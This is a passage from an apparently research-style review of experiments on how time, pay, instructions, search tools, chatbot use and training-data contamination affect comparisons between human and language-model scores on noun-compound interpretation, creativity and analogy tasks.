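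The closest evidence comes from the psychologists Connell and Lynott, whose work Coil and Shwartz cited on the effort of interpreting compounds. In *Flexible Shortcuts* (2012), they showed people 27 new compounds, such as "octopus apartment", "whale knife" and "elephant complaint". They mixed in 14 familiar ones, such as "hospital wing", to check that people were paying attention.

In the first experiment, 24 native English speakers pressed one key if a compound made sense and another if it was nonsense. The researchers told them to be quick and accurate. They excluded one person who called most of the familiar compounds nonsense. The others accepted 31.6% of the new compounds, taking an average of 2.6 seconds to accept one and 2.4 seconds to reject one.

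In the second experiment, another 18 people saw the same compounds but pressed "yes" only if they could think of a meaning, which they then typed. They succeeded on 68.5% of the new compounds. They took 3.3 seconds on average to think of a meaning and 3.7 seconds to give up, measured up to the key press, before any typing.

The researchers also counted how often the two nouns in each compound occurred within a few words of each other, in either order, in a trillion words of web text. In both experiments, people rejected a compound more often, and faster, if its nouns rarely occurred together. We calculated the effect on acceptance from the researchers' coefficients, which allow for how common each word is. When two nouns occurred together ten times as often, the odds that people accepted the compound were about 2.4 times as high in the first experiment and 1.75 times as high in the second.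 But the count didn't predict how long people took to think of a meaning when they succeeded.

Twenty other people had tried to interpret the compounds with no time limit, and for them the count didn't reliably predict success. The correlation was 0.18 across only 27 compounds, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.52, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. We therefore can't conclude from it that word statistics stop mattering once people have time to think.

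### A cheap shortcut and a costlier simulation

Lynott and Connell had already proposed an explanation for such results in *Embodied conceptual combination* (2010). They argued that people understand compounds with two systems that work together. One uses associations between words, learned from how often the words occur together. The other is mental simulation, in which people partly re-create what it is like to see, touch or use a thing. The word "cactus" quickly brings "prickly" to mind, while forming a detailed idea of a green desert plant takes slightly more time and more effort.

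Simulation produces a meaning when two ideas can fit into one situation. Beetles have to eat and a cactus is plausible food, so a "cactus beetle" could be a beetle that feeds on cacti. A person can also take only the spikiness of the cactus and imagine a spiky beetle.

People who only have to say whether "cactus beetle" makes sense may not need to imagine anything, because they can reasonably guess "yes" if the two words seem to belong together. If they have to state a meaning, they usually can't rely on that guess, but they can still decide that a compound isn't worth the effort because its words don't seem to belong together. The researchers accept that people will sometimes give up on a compound they could have explained if they had kept trying.

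The theory also allows for explanations that take very little thought. *Embodied conceptual combination* gives "a type of beetle" as a possible definition of "cactus beetle", which is much like the catch-all answers that Coil and Shwartz deleted from the older dataset. The paper also notes that someone who knows what a sun holiday is can define a snow holiday by swapping one word. That definition is perfectly good. Low effort should therefore worsen people's definitions only slightly when they know a similar compound, and more when they don't.

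The same paper describes an experiment by Solomon and Barsalou in which changing the questions got people to think harder without more time or pay. Participants had to say whether a property was true of an object, such as "yellow" for a lemon. They mostly relied on word associations until the researchers added misleading pairs such as "monkey" and "banana", which are associated even though a banana isn't a property of a monkey. Once word association led to errors, people relied on it less.

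Connell and Lynott's two experiments were small, used separate groups of people, and changed the question along with the depth of thought. A person could consider "whale knife" nonsense and still come up with "a knife used by whalers" when asked for a meaning. The rise from 31.6% to 68.5% therefore doesn't show that thinking harder doubled anyone's success. Connell and Lynott also didn't grade the meanings and excluded only blank or invalid answers, such as "I don't know", so the 68.5% isn't comparable with the 73.33% that graders accepted from Coil and Shwartz's crowdworkers.

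In a follow-up, *Do linguistic distributional information and constituent sensorimotor similarity affect people's comprehension*, Lynott, Connell and Lakhzoum (2024) again found that word statistics helped people with both tasks. But the effects were stronger when people had to produce a meaning. This also complicates the theory, because the shortcut is supposed to be less adequate for that task.

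### Whether half a minute is long enough

The crowdworkers' pay implied about 29 seconds per compound, including typing. At 40 words a minute, a ten-word explanation takes 15 seconds to type, which leaves 14 seconds for reading and thinking. That is about four times as long as Connell and Lynott's participants needed to think of a meaning. Their second experiment took about 20 minutes for 41 compounds, or 29 seconds each, including the instructions and a break. The participants worked at least as fast as the crowdworkers probably did, and still found a meaning for most of the compounds.

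The claim that people combine concepts too slowly is therefore a weak explanation for GPT-3's lead, but it isn't ruled out. People took 3.3 seconds to find any meaning at all, and finding a good one may take longer. Someone who first reads "elephant complaint" as a large complaint might need more time to arrive at a complaint about elephants in the area. Some of Coil and Shwartz's compounds may also have been harder than the ones people were timed on.

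Participants may still have lacked motivation. They gave up on nearly a third of the new compounds after less than four seconds on average, although most people in earlier studies had found a meaning for each of them. The instructions encouraged speed, but there was no deadline, and participants could easily have thought for another ten seconds. Crowdworkers could also have had enough time and not used it, in which case a better reward might help but a longer time limit wouldn't.

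### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) ran the most demanding test of rewards, reported in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems on which people often make predictable mistakes. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, a normal amount for a laboratory study. Others could earn about $130, more than the typical participant's monthly income. The researchers randomly assigned the size of the bonus by session.

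The problems included:

- reflection questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball (the answer is 5, but many people say 10);
- base-rate questions, such as the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer when the disease is rare;
- card problems, in which students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule;
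- estimates of unfamiliar quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's answers toward it.

The base-rate and card problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The table shows the results when the bonus was 100 times as large.

| Problem | Extra time per question | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 56 seconds (35%) | 38% | +10 points |
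| Base rates, abstract | 142 seconds (47%) | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 191 seconds (52%) | 25% | +8 points |
| Cards, abstract | 52 seconds (30%) | 19% | −5 points |
| Cards, realistic | 29 seconds (28%) | 59% | +3 points |
| Estimates | 24 seconds (24%) | Not scored this way | Pull of the irrelevant number unchanged |

Students clearly tried harder, taking 39% longer overall, but only their improvement on the reflection questions was statistically significant. Across the five problems scored as right or wrong, the average gain was 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 8. The results are most precise for the abstract problems, where the researchers could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points. On the intuitive versions, gains as large as 14 to 18 points remain possible.

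Enke and colleagues conclude that effort helps people resist a tempting answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. A student who checks whether the ball costs 10 shillings will notice the mistake, but one who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can spend three extra minutes on the question without solving it. Explaining compounds probably involves both kinds of difficulty. A worker could improve an answer like "a type of beetle" with more effort, but might never think of the right connection between two obscure nouns.

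In an earlier study, people who answered more slowly did better on a realistic version of the card task. The large bonus made the Nairobi students 28% slower on a similar problem but barely improved their accuracy. This makes it more likely that the slow answerers in the earlier study were more careful or more able to begin with. Among students with the same bonus, Enke and colleagues found that an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of correct answers. This could understate the benefit of time, because people also slow down on questions they find difficult.

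The Nairobi experiment is a weaker guide to crowdwork than the size of its bonus suggests. Its students lost nothing by being slow, and even without a bonus they spent between 99 and 425 seconds per question, including reading the instructions. A crowdworker paid per compound earns less per hour by taking longer. The experiment tested the effect of offering a bonus to people who weren't in a hurry, not the effect of removing a penalty for taking time.

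It does show that intuitions about incentives can be very wrong. The researchers asked 68 people with a background in experimental economics to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% between no bonus and the small one, and by another 25% with the large one. Critics who say a human baseline would rise sharply with better pay could be making the same mistake, at least for problems with a single right answer.

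### More time on divergent thinking tests

Extra time has a larger effect when people have to produce many ideas. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 57 results from 12 studies that gave people either less or more time for the same creativity task. People with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with more time would score at about the 79th percentile of those with less time.

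Originality rose by 0.89 standard deviations. The average gains in the number of ideas and the number of categories were also large, but the results varied so much that chance could explain these gains. Nearly all the studies that reported originality here seem to have used a common method, counting the uncommon ideas on each person's list. A longer list usually contains more uncommon ideas even if the typical idea is no better, so the rise in originality doesn't show that time improved each idea.

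The evidence has other weaknesses. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the 12 studies as weak and the other five as moderate. They also found signs that the overall average was too high, possibly because studies with small effects are less likely to be published. However, three extreme results from a single study may have produced those signs instead. In the ten American studies, the average gain was lower, at 0.55.

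A larger analysis, *Is more time better for divergent thinking?* (Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, 2021), reached a similar conclusion, with an average gain of 0.67 standard deviations from extra time across 237 results from 22 studies. The two analyses probably share some studies, so they aren't fully independent. Paek and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra time shrinks as people get more of it. Participants in Koivisto and Grassini's comparison with chatbots had only 30 seconds per object, so they might have gained more from an extra minute than people who already had ten.

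Removing the time limit seems to help less than setting a longer one. Paek and colleagues report a gain of 0.49 in studies that compared timed with untimed conditions, and 0.90 in studies that compared different amounts of time. Said-Metwaly and colleagues found almost no gain in the number of ideas from unlimited time (0.10) but a very large one from a longer fixed period (2.25), although only three of their studies tested the latter. One explanation is that people who can leave whenever they like stop when the easy ideas run out, while people who have to fill ten minutes keep looking. If so, researchers can't assume that participants did their best just because they had unlimited time.

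### Asking people to be creative

Instructions also change scores. Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined 165 results from 38 studies in which some people were explicitly asked for creative or original ideas and others received standard instructions. The request raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations overall. It raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations but hardly changed the number of ideas (0.02).

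The originality figure is probably too high, because there were signs of publication bias and the average fell to between 0.70 and 0.74 when the researchers removed extreme results one at a time. The gain was much larger without a time limit (1.84) than with one (0.49). These two figures come from different studies, so some other difference between the studies could explain the gap, but people plausibly need time to act on a request for unusual ideas.

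In *What Should People Be Told When They Take a Divergent Thinking Test?*, Acar, Runco and Park (2020) used 204 results from 31 studies to measure the effect of asking for particular kinds of ideas, compared with the usual instruction to give as many ideas as possible. Asking for creative ideas produced a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, and asking for good ideas produced a gain of 0.27. Asking for original ideas didn't help, with an average change of −0.16.

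This figure and the gain of 0.83 in originality can both be right because they measure different things. Said-Metwaly and colleagues looked at originality scores after any request for creativity, while Acar and colleagues looked at overall performance after a request specifically for originality. People who look for rare ideas may write fewer ideas in total, which would lower their overall performance even if their originality improved.

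*Ready, set, create* describes an experiment in which each participant did one task with instructions to be creative and another with instructions to produce as many ideas as possible. Participants gave better but fewer answers when told to be creative. Whether the creativity instruction helped therefore depends on whether researchers score the quality of the ideas or count them.

These experiments show that a sentence of guidance can raise people's scores by a quarter of a standard deviation or more. GPT-4 received an extra hint about varying the origins of its words, but the experiments don't show how much that hint would have helped the DAT volunteers.

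### Paying for creative work

Money has less consistent effects on creative work than time does. *Incentivizing Creativity* (Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke, 2019) reports a large laboratory experiment in which a performance bonus substantially increased output on both a creative task and a simple one, while an unconditional pay increase helped only on the simple task. Paying crowdworkers a higher flat rate might therefore improve their explanations less than rewarding good ones would, although a higher rate would also make slowing down less costly for them.

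The type of task also matters. Charness and Grieco found that competing for a prize improved people's work on creative tasks with set goals and constraints, but not on open ones. The prizes weren't large; Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?* mentions one of $9, on top of $5 for turning up. A bonus might also help people explain compounds, since that task is closer to the constrained type: the answer has to account for two particular words. But *How do Incentives Affect Creativity?* (2012), which used a word-based creative task, found very small differences between a flat fee, payment by results and a competition. People's scores depended mostly on their individual skill.

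*Incentives and Creativity in Groups* (Sarrazin, 2026), a newer experiment, separated the number of ideas from their quality and originality. In groups of three, 480 people wrote pairs of clue words to help another person guess each target word, without using three banned words. They first worked alone, then commented on each other's clues, revised them and chose one pair as a group. Another 160 people did the guessing.

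Some groups received a flat payment. Others could earn a bonus for doing better than competing groups on quantity (the number of clue pairs), quality (how easily the guesser found the word) or originality (how far the clues were from the target in meaning). Sarrazin counted a group's final choice as innovative if it was in the top quarter for originality and above average in quality. With flat pay, 4.6% of final choices were innovative. The quantity bonus raised this rate by 7.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant. The quality bonus raised it by 4.6 points, just short of significance at the 5% level, and the originality bonus raised it by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance.

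Later clue pairs tended to be more original than earlier ones, a pattern creativity researchers call the serial order effect. People seem to have found original clues by continuing after the obvious ones ran out, which probably also helps explain why longer time limits raise originality scores. Sarrazin suggests that paying directly for originality failed because people weren't sure what would count as original. A bonus for good explanations of compounds could fail too if workers don't know what graders will accept.

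Writing more ideas helps only if someone picks the good ones. The groups tended to delete or tone down their most original clues, and none of the bonuses prevented this. A group's submitted answer can therefore be less original than its members' best ideas, much as a model's single answer can be worse than the best of five.

Sarrazin also reviews experiments in which incentives failed or backfired. In one, by Erat and Gneezy, people who competed for a reward worked harder but produced less creative results. Other researchers found that incentives hurt performance on puzzles with a single solution, and that very large rewards can make people perform worse under pressure. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bigger prize will always improve performance.

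### How much of a model's lead these gains could cover

The table sets out the main results. The units differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable from row to row.

| What changed | Score | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus 100 times as large | Reflection questions | +10 points, from 38% |
| Bonus 100 times as large | Five types of reasoning question combined | +4 points, not significant |
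| More time | Divergent thinking, overall | +0.67 to +0.81 standard deviations |
| Request for creative ideas | Divergent thinking, overall | +0.24 to +0.26 standard deviations |
| Request for creative ideas | Originality | +0.83 standard deviations, probably too high |
| Bonus for the number of ideas | Share of groups' final choices that were innovative | +7 points, from 4.6% |

GPT-3 led the crowdworkers by about 10 percentage points. If better incentives helped with noun compounds as much as they helped with reflection questions, they would nearly close that gap. If they helped only as much as they did across the five types of reasoning question, they would close about a third of it. The first estimate is more apt where people submitted the first thing that came to mind, and the second where they couldn't see any sensible connection. We can't tell from Coil and Shwartz's results how many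 of the 28 rejected human answers were of each type.

Time could matter more in creativity comparisons. Haase and colleagues reported average AUT scores for models at the 66th to 78th percentiles, or about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above the average person on a bell curve. People gain about as much from a longer time limit, so more time could erase most of such a lead, but only if the human sample had been short of time. More time couldn't reduce GPT-4's lead over the average DAT volunteer, because those volunteers apparently had no time limit.

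## Experiments that change access to knowledge

Extra time and better pay don't change what people know, so researchers have tested how much knowledge matters by letting some participants use a search engine or a chatbot while others worked from memory. Most of these experiments test creativity, not the interpretation of noun compounds. They suggest that outside help can improve an individual's results but make a group's ideas less varied.

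### A search engine during a creativity test

Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, gave 244 undergraduates three minutes to list uses for a shield or an umbrella. They randomly assigned students either to use Google or to stay on the survey page, and an assistant discreetly watched to make sure they followed the instructions. The Google results for a shield included only blocking attacks and hitting people, while the top result for an umbrella listed ten uses, including as a walking stick and as decoration.

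Students with Google listed 9.7 uses for an umbrella on average, compared with 7.8 for students without it. For a shield, students with Google listed 5.9 uses and those without it listed 6.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Search therefore helped when it returned ready-made answers, which students could copy without thinking of anything new.

The researchers then pooled the lists of students who had worked separately and counted the distinct uses in each pool. For the umbrella, Google users produced more distinct uses in groups of up to eight, but students without Google produced more in groups of nine or more. Many Google users had apparently found the same page, since 13 of the 68 began with the same three uses in the same order. Thirty-one umbrella uses appeared on only one student's list. The 55 students without Google supplied 20 of these, and the 68 with Google supplied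 11.

With the shield, groups of every size did better without Google. The researchers drew 10,000 random groups of each size, but always from the same few dozen students per condition. With different students, Google might have stopped helping at a different point.

Oppenheimer and Patterson also reanalyzed a 2023 experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which 297 people listed up to five uses each for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin. Google had made individuals' ideas more effective but hadn't changed their number, novelty or creativity. The limit of five may have hidden a difference in number, because participants reached it 81% of the time. Five new coders sorted the ideas into categories, and larger groups had more distinct uses without Google in all 20 combinations of coder and object. These 20 results aren't independent, because the coders all sorted the same people's answers.

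The evidence on quality is weaker. Two raters scored the ideas for shields and umbrellas, but they disagreed so much that the researchers had to analyze their scores separately. In the older data, 19 of the 20 ideas with a perfect creativity score came from people without Google, though the researchers warn against relying on so few ideas.

Letting people search could therefore raise an individual's score on a well-documented object while reducing the variety of a group's answers, where people have an advantage over models. Search has also changed. Oppenheimer and Patterson found that before May 2024, a Google search for creative uses of a knee brace suggested only supporting an injured knee. Google has since added AI-written answers that sometimes propose plausible new uses, so participants allowed to use Google today may also be getting help from a language model.

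Oliva (2026), in *The Pros and Cons of Using Technology for a Creative Task*, compared people working alone, with Google and with ChatGPT. People had more ideas, and more creative ones, with ChatGPT than with Google or alone, but using technology made the ideas less varied.

### People, chatbots, and people with chatbots

Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment. They gave 1,250 Americans on Prolific ten minutes to write up to 1,000 characters about either an invention or a future society. Participants earned £2, plus £5 if their text was among the 10% rated most creative. 688 participants worked alone and 309 used a chatbot. The rest worked alone but knew they were competing against AI, and knowing this made no difference to their average score.

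The researchers also collected 224 texts from ChatGPT running GPT-4 and 216 from Google's Bard. Over 3,000 people rated the texts from 0 to 10. Compared with people working alone, GPT-4 scored 1.9 points higher, people with a chatbot scored 0.5 points higher, and Bard scored 0.9 points lower.

The 86 participants who chose to use GPT-4 averaged 5.8, well below the 7.2 that GPT-4 averaged by itself. The researchers suspect that prompting explains the difference. They had asked the chatbots for four "alternative and creative answers", whereas participants probably just entered the question as given. They also point to an earlier experiment by Charness and Grieco, which used GPT-3.5 and a prompt that didn't ask for creativity. Raters in that experiment scored the AI texts below people's.

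The half-point gain from chatbot access is uncertain. The paper describes the assignment to groups as random, but the recruitment notice for the chatbot group was addressed to people who already had a ChatGPT or Bard account, and such people may write differently even without a chatbot. When five research assistants rated all the texts, the gain was only 0.14 points. The paper reports this smaller gain as not significant in the text but as significant at the 5% level in its table.

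Bohren and colleagues also checked whether hasty participants had lowered the human score. About a fifth had finished in under three minutes, and raters found their texts less creative. Excluding them reduced GPT-4's lead by 11%, so such haste explains only a small part of the lead. But many of the remaining participants might also have written better texts if they had used the full ten minutes.

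### What a chatbot supplies besides knowledge

A person asked to explain "chocolate crocodile" can look up "crocodile" in a dictionary but still has to work out how the two concepts combine. A web search may turn up chocolate bunnies, or a shop that sells chocolate crocodiles. A chatbot also adds knowledge, but it can combine the concepts and write the whole explanation, so a person's score with a chatbot doesn't show how well they would combine concepts themselves if they knew more.

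In the experiment by Bohren and colleagues, the chatbots seem to have done much of the writing. Participants with a chatbot wrote 20% more text than those working alone, in 7% less time. Raters who had to guess which texts came from AI picked 61% of GPT-4's texts, 59% of those by people with a chatbot and 37% of those by people working alone. If every text in the chatbot group were either entirely a person's or entirely GPT-4's, about 94% would have to be GPT-4's to produce that 59%. This estimate is rough because most participants used GPT-3.5 and many texts were probably mixtures.

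The texts also became more alike. A program clustered similar texts among each group's 100 best and found 52 distinct ideas from people working alone, 38 from people with a chatbot and 36 from GPT-4. With a looser definition of similarity, the counts were 10, 6 and 7.

Records of what people ask a chatbot would help separate the facts it supplies from the ideas it supplies. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some participants in a laboratory writing task access to ChatGPT and used detailed logs to measure, among other things, how often they requested ideas. For noun compounds, a cleaner test of knowledge would be to give participants facts about the two nouns, or a list of similar compounds, without a tool that can write the answer.

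### How often crowdworkers use AI uninvited

People may also use chatbots in studies meant to measure unaided performance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often this happens. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over time. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions.

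That 1% is an average over all kinds of studies, and the rate could be much higher in creative tasks. About 12% of the assisted submissions involved creative work. If one in a hundred submissions were for creative tasks, workers would have used ChatGPT in about 12% of those creative submissions. The histories also leave out other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers used more than once a month. But the study selected weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raised the estimate.

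Other researchers report higher figures, mostly for tasks that involve writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) trained a program to distinguish human-written from AI-written summaries and applied it to work from Mechanical Turk. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 people in which nearly a third of Prolific users reported using AI for some of their survey work. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared recorded keystrokes with submitted answers to find text that participants couldn't have typed. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for repeated copying and pasting and asked people whether they had used AI.

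| Source | Setting | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | Mechanical Turk, summarizing text | 33–46% of workers |
| Stanford Graduate School of Business | Prolific, reports of past use | Nearly a third of users |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, three studies in 2025 | About 9% of participants |
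| Xu and Malkin | A five-minute survey in 2025 | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of studies, 2022–2026 | 1% of submissions |

The 84% figure comes from only 49 people, who may not be typical workers. About 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some were working together or running several accounts. Software that completes a whole survey without a person seems to be less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk as probably not human, but fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from 12 other suppliers. Prolific funded the study and developed the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect. The lead researcher thinks the flagged responses came from older scripted programs, not chatbots.

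### What uninvited AI use does to a human baseline

The effect of AI use on an average score depends on how many people use AI and how much it helps them. In the keystroke study, the 9% suspected of outsourcing their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An advantage of 1.5 would raise the overall average by 0.09 × 1.5, or about 0.14 standard deviations. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the same advantage would raise the average by only 0.015 standard deviations.

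Coil and Shwartz tested a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT, so their crowdworkers probably had little help from AI. If someone repeated the study and 9% of participants submitted GPT-3's answers as their own, GPT-3's lead of 10.5 percentage points would shrink to about 9.6. If 84% did, the lead would shrink to 1.7, because most of the answers counted as human would be GPT-3's.

AI use doesn't always go with a higher score. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants understood the survey. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suggest that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Such participants could raise the human score on a test that asks for explanations and lower it on a commonsense test with fixed answers.

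AI answers also make a human sample look less varied. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for other answers. Even a few heavy AI users could therefore weaken a comparison of human groups' ideas with those of models.

Graders may also use AI. If a grader asks a chatbot whether a model's explanation of "chocolate crocodile" is acceptable, one model is grading another. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved answers with a fixed range, such as choices and ratings. Prolific's detector for AI use checks only open-ended questions, so it does not cover these answers.

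Simple measures can discourage AI use, but none is reliable. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific participants for AI use when they gave no instruction about it, and none of 50 when they asked participants not to use it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Workers also risk little by ignoring a ban. Among AI-assisted submissions that had received a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 that violated a clear ban on AI, and the workers were paid for all of them.

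### Checking that an item is new to a model

An experimenter can stop a person from searching but can't easily remove knowledge from a trained model. Researchers instead look for items that probably weren't in the model's training text. Coil and Shwartz, and later Rambelli and colleagues, chose compounds that were rare in large collections of web text. This test is easy to run, but the collection may contain only part of the training text. If it contained a random tenth, a compound that occurs 28 times in the full text would still be missing from the collection about 5% of the time.

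Searching the full training text would remove that uncertainty, but developers of leading models rarely publish it. A search for the exact compound would also miss "a crocodile made of chocolate", equivalents in other languages and, most importantly, close relatives such as "chocolate bunny", which provide the same pattern. The search for copied wording in GPT-3's explanations had the same limitation.

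Another approach is to write items after the model's training has ended. A model that can't search the web can't have encountered those items unless someone had already written the same phrase. But a new item can follow an old pattern. If someone coined "chocolate axolotl" tomorrow, a model trained on text about chocolate bunnies and axolotls could explain it as easily as an item from last year. The protection also ends when researchers publish the items, because developers may include them in the next model's training text.

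Prior knowledge is especially likely to distort comparisons on standard creativity items. Oppenheimer and Patterson note that an internet search for creative uses of a brick brings up databases of participants' answers from dozens of studies. A model trained on web text may have seen those answers, but most people taking the test have not. The researchers chose the shield and the umbrella partly because nobody had posted full sets of answers for those objects.

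Researchers could estimate how much earlier exposure helps a model by testing people and models on both well-known and new objects, then comparing the model's lead on each. Suppose a model averages 3.6 on the well-known objects and 3.2 on the new ones, while people average 3.0 and 2.8. The model's lead is 0.6 on the well-known objects and 0.4 on the new ones, so exposure might account for the extra 0.2. Testing only the model would suggest an effect of 0.4, but people's scores show that the new objects were also harder. The test would need many objects, because any two differ in other ways, such as how common they are or how many parts they have.

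Koivisto and Grassini's comparison can't provide this estimate, because all four of its objects were ordinary. Its originality scores don't show whether an idea was new to the model, because an idea that appeared many times in the training text can still score well with both human raters and a computer. Studies that compare models' output with training text have mostly counted shared word sequences, so an old idea in new words would pass as original.

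### Giving people and models the same knowledge

Another part of the experiment by Bohren and colleagues comes closest to giving people and the model equal knowledge. The participants in the writing task also played 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, as did GPT-4. The researchers chose the game because almost everyone knows the rules and the standard advice to play at random. In one condition, however, the opponent never played scissors, which both people and GPT-4 could learn only by playing.

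A win earned one point and a draw half a point. The opponent chose randomly between rock and paper, so over the last 12 rounds a player who always chose paper would average 9 points, and one who chose at random would average 6. People averaged 6.8 and GPT-4 averaged 6.3. Both learned to play rock less often, but people switched to paper more than GPT-4 did. Against an opponent who played all three moves equally often, people and GPT-4 did about equally well.

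People did better than GPT-4 in a game where neither side could rely on earlier knowledge of the opponent, although GPT-4 had beaten the average person at writing. The game tests a different skill, so this doesn't show that GPT-4's lead in writing came from knowledge. The conditions also differed, since people earned £0.20 per point, and GPT-4 had to choose each move in a chat, with no instruction to reason about the opponent's pattern.

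None of these experiments equalized people's and models' knowledge for conceptual combination. Li and colleagues came closer with compounds made from random strings, but they gave these only to GPT-3. A fuller experiment would teach people and models the same invented concepts, check that they had learned them, and then ask what new pairs of those concepts mean. Puzzles that use a reordered alphabet apply a similar idea to analogies.

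Even if a test used invented concepts, people and models could still draw on familiar patterns. Someone who reads that "blick" is a sweet food and a "dax" is an animal can interpret "blick dax" by analogy with a chocolate bunny. Researchers could train a small model on text without such compounds, but they can't remove the pattern from an adult's memory. It would be easier to give people more knowledge by showing half the participants several similar compounds before each test item. If their scores rose close to the model's while the other half's stayed low, knowledge of similar cases would be a strong explanation for the gap. If the examples made little difference, researchers would have to look for another explanation, such as effort or grading.

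## Experiments that change the model's effort or give both sides the same time

More time and clearer instructions can raise people's scores, and equivalent changes can raise a model's, so a comparison can underrate either side. Most experiments that vary a model's examples, tools, reasoning or working time use grammar, puzzles, mathematics or programming, so they provide only indirect evidence about tasks like explaining the phrase "chocolate crocodile".

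### Two example sentences against 40 practice trials

In the hardest sentences Lampinen studied, a singular noun sits between two plural ones, as in "The dogs that the boy near the trees...". The next verb has to match "boy", so it should be "sees" rather than "see". People had 40 practice trials before the test, but the model Chinchilla did better than them with only two example sentences.

The examples were easier than the test. One of them, "The computer that the children build is fancy", has no distracting phrase like "near the trees". With eight examples, Chinchilla's error rate stayed below 10% in every condition, and a model a tenth of its size also beat the human scores.

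The examples probably didn't teach Chinchilla any grammar. Even when none of the eight examples contained a nested clause, it made far fewer errors than people on the hardest sentences. Lampinen's explanation is that a language model learns to continue all kinds of web text, including hurried forum posts and jokes written in bad grammar, so a wrong verb can be a reasonable prediction until there is some sign that the text was written carefully. People in a laboratory already know that the experimenter wants the right answer.

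Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. Even after the practice trials, people were not clearly better than chance the first time they met the hardest sentences in the main test. They may have improved with experience. By our calculation from the published coefficient, the odds of an error fell by about 21% with each further encounter, though this trend just missed statistical significance. Only 55 people finished the experiment, so their first-trial error rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The tasks also differed slightly, since people looked for grammatical errors as they read, while the model chose between two verbs.

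Examples also helped GPT-3 explain noun compounds. It gave fewer unacceptable explanations than people when its prompt included examples, but more with the barest prompt that Li and colleagues used.

### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

Giving a model a tool can also raise its score, but researchers then have to decide whether the tool removed an irrelevant obstacle or did part of the task. This question is central to a dispute about analogies.

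In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems tested. Some problems used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m".

Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 relied on similar puzzles in its training text, and so did Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. Both pairs of critics tested models on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which are unlikely to appear on the web. In one alphabet, the letters from "k" onward run k, w, b, f, z, t, so moving the last letter of "k w b f" two places forward gives "k w b t". Models did worse on these puzzles than on ones with the normal alphabet, and both pairs concluded that the earlier success had depended on familiar material.

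Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that they had designed many of the original problems from scratch, including number puzzles on which GPT-3 outscored people. They also argued that shuffling the alphabet adds a counting task, and language models were known to count badly. To see that "t" comes two places after "f" in the shuffled alphabet, a model has to count positions in an unfamiliar list.

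They tested this explanation by giving the puzzles to GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. About 200 people recruited through Prolific each did six puzzles in at most ten minutes, for $3. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people when it couldn't use code, and about as well when it could. It wrote the code without being told to, and used it only to find the positions of letters.

GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong, for an accuracy of about 58%. With so few puzzles, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so a modest difference between GPT-4 and people could have gone unnoticed.

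The experiment also changed more than access to code. The researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, but they let the version with code reason in writing first, which it usually did. When the version with code declined to answer, they ran it again until it gave an answer. Some of the improvement that Webb and colleagues attribute to counting could therefore have come from written reasoning. A third version that could reason in writing but not run code would have separated the two effects. One result does support their explanation. Among ten puzzles that required GPT-4 to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it solved only the one on which it used code to measure the gap.

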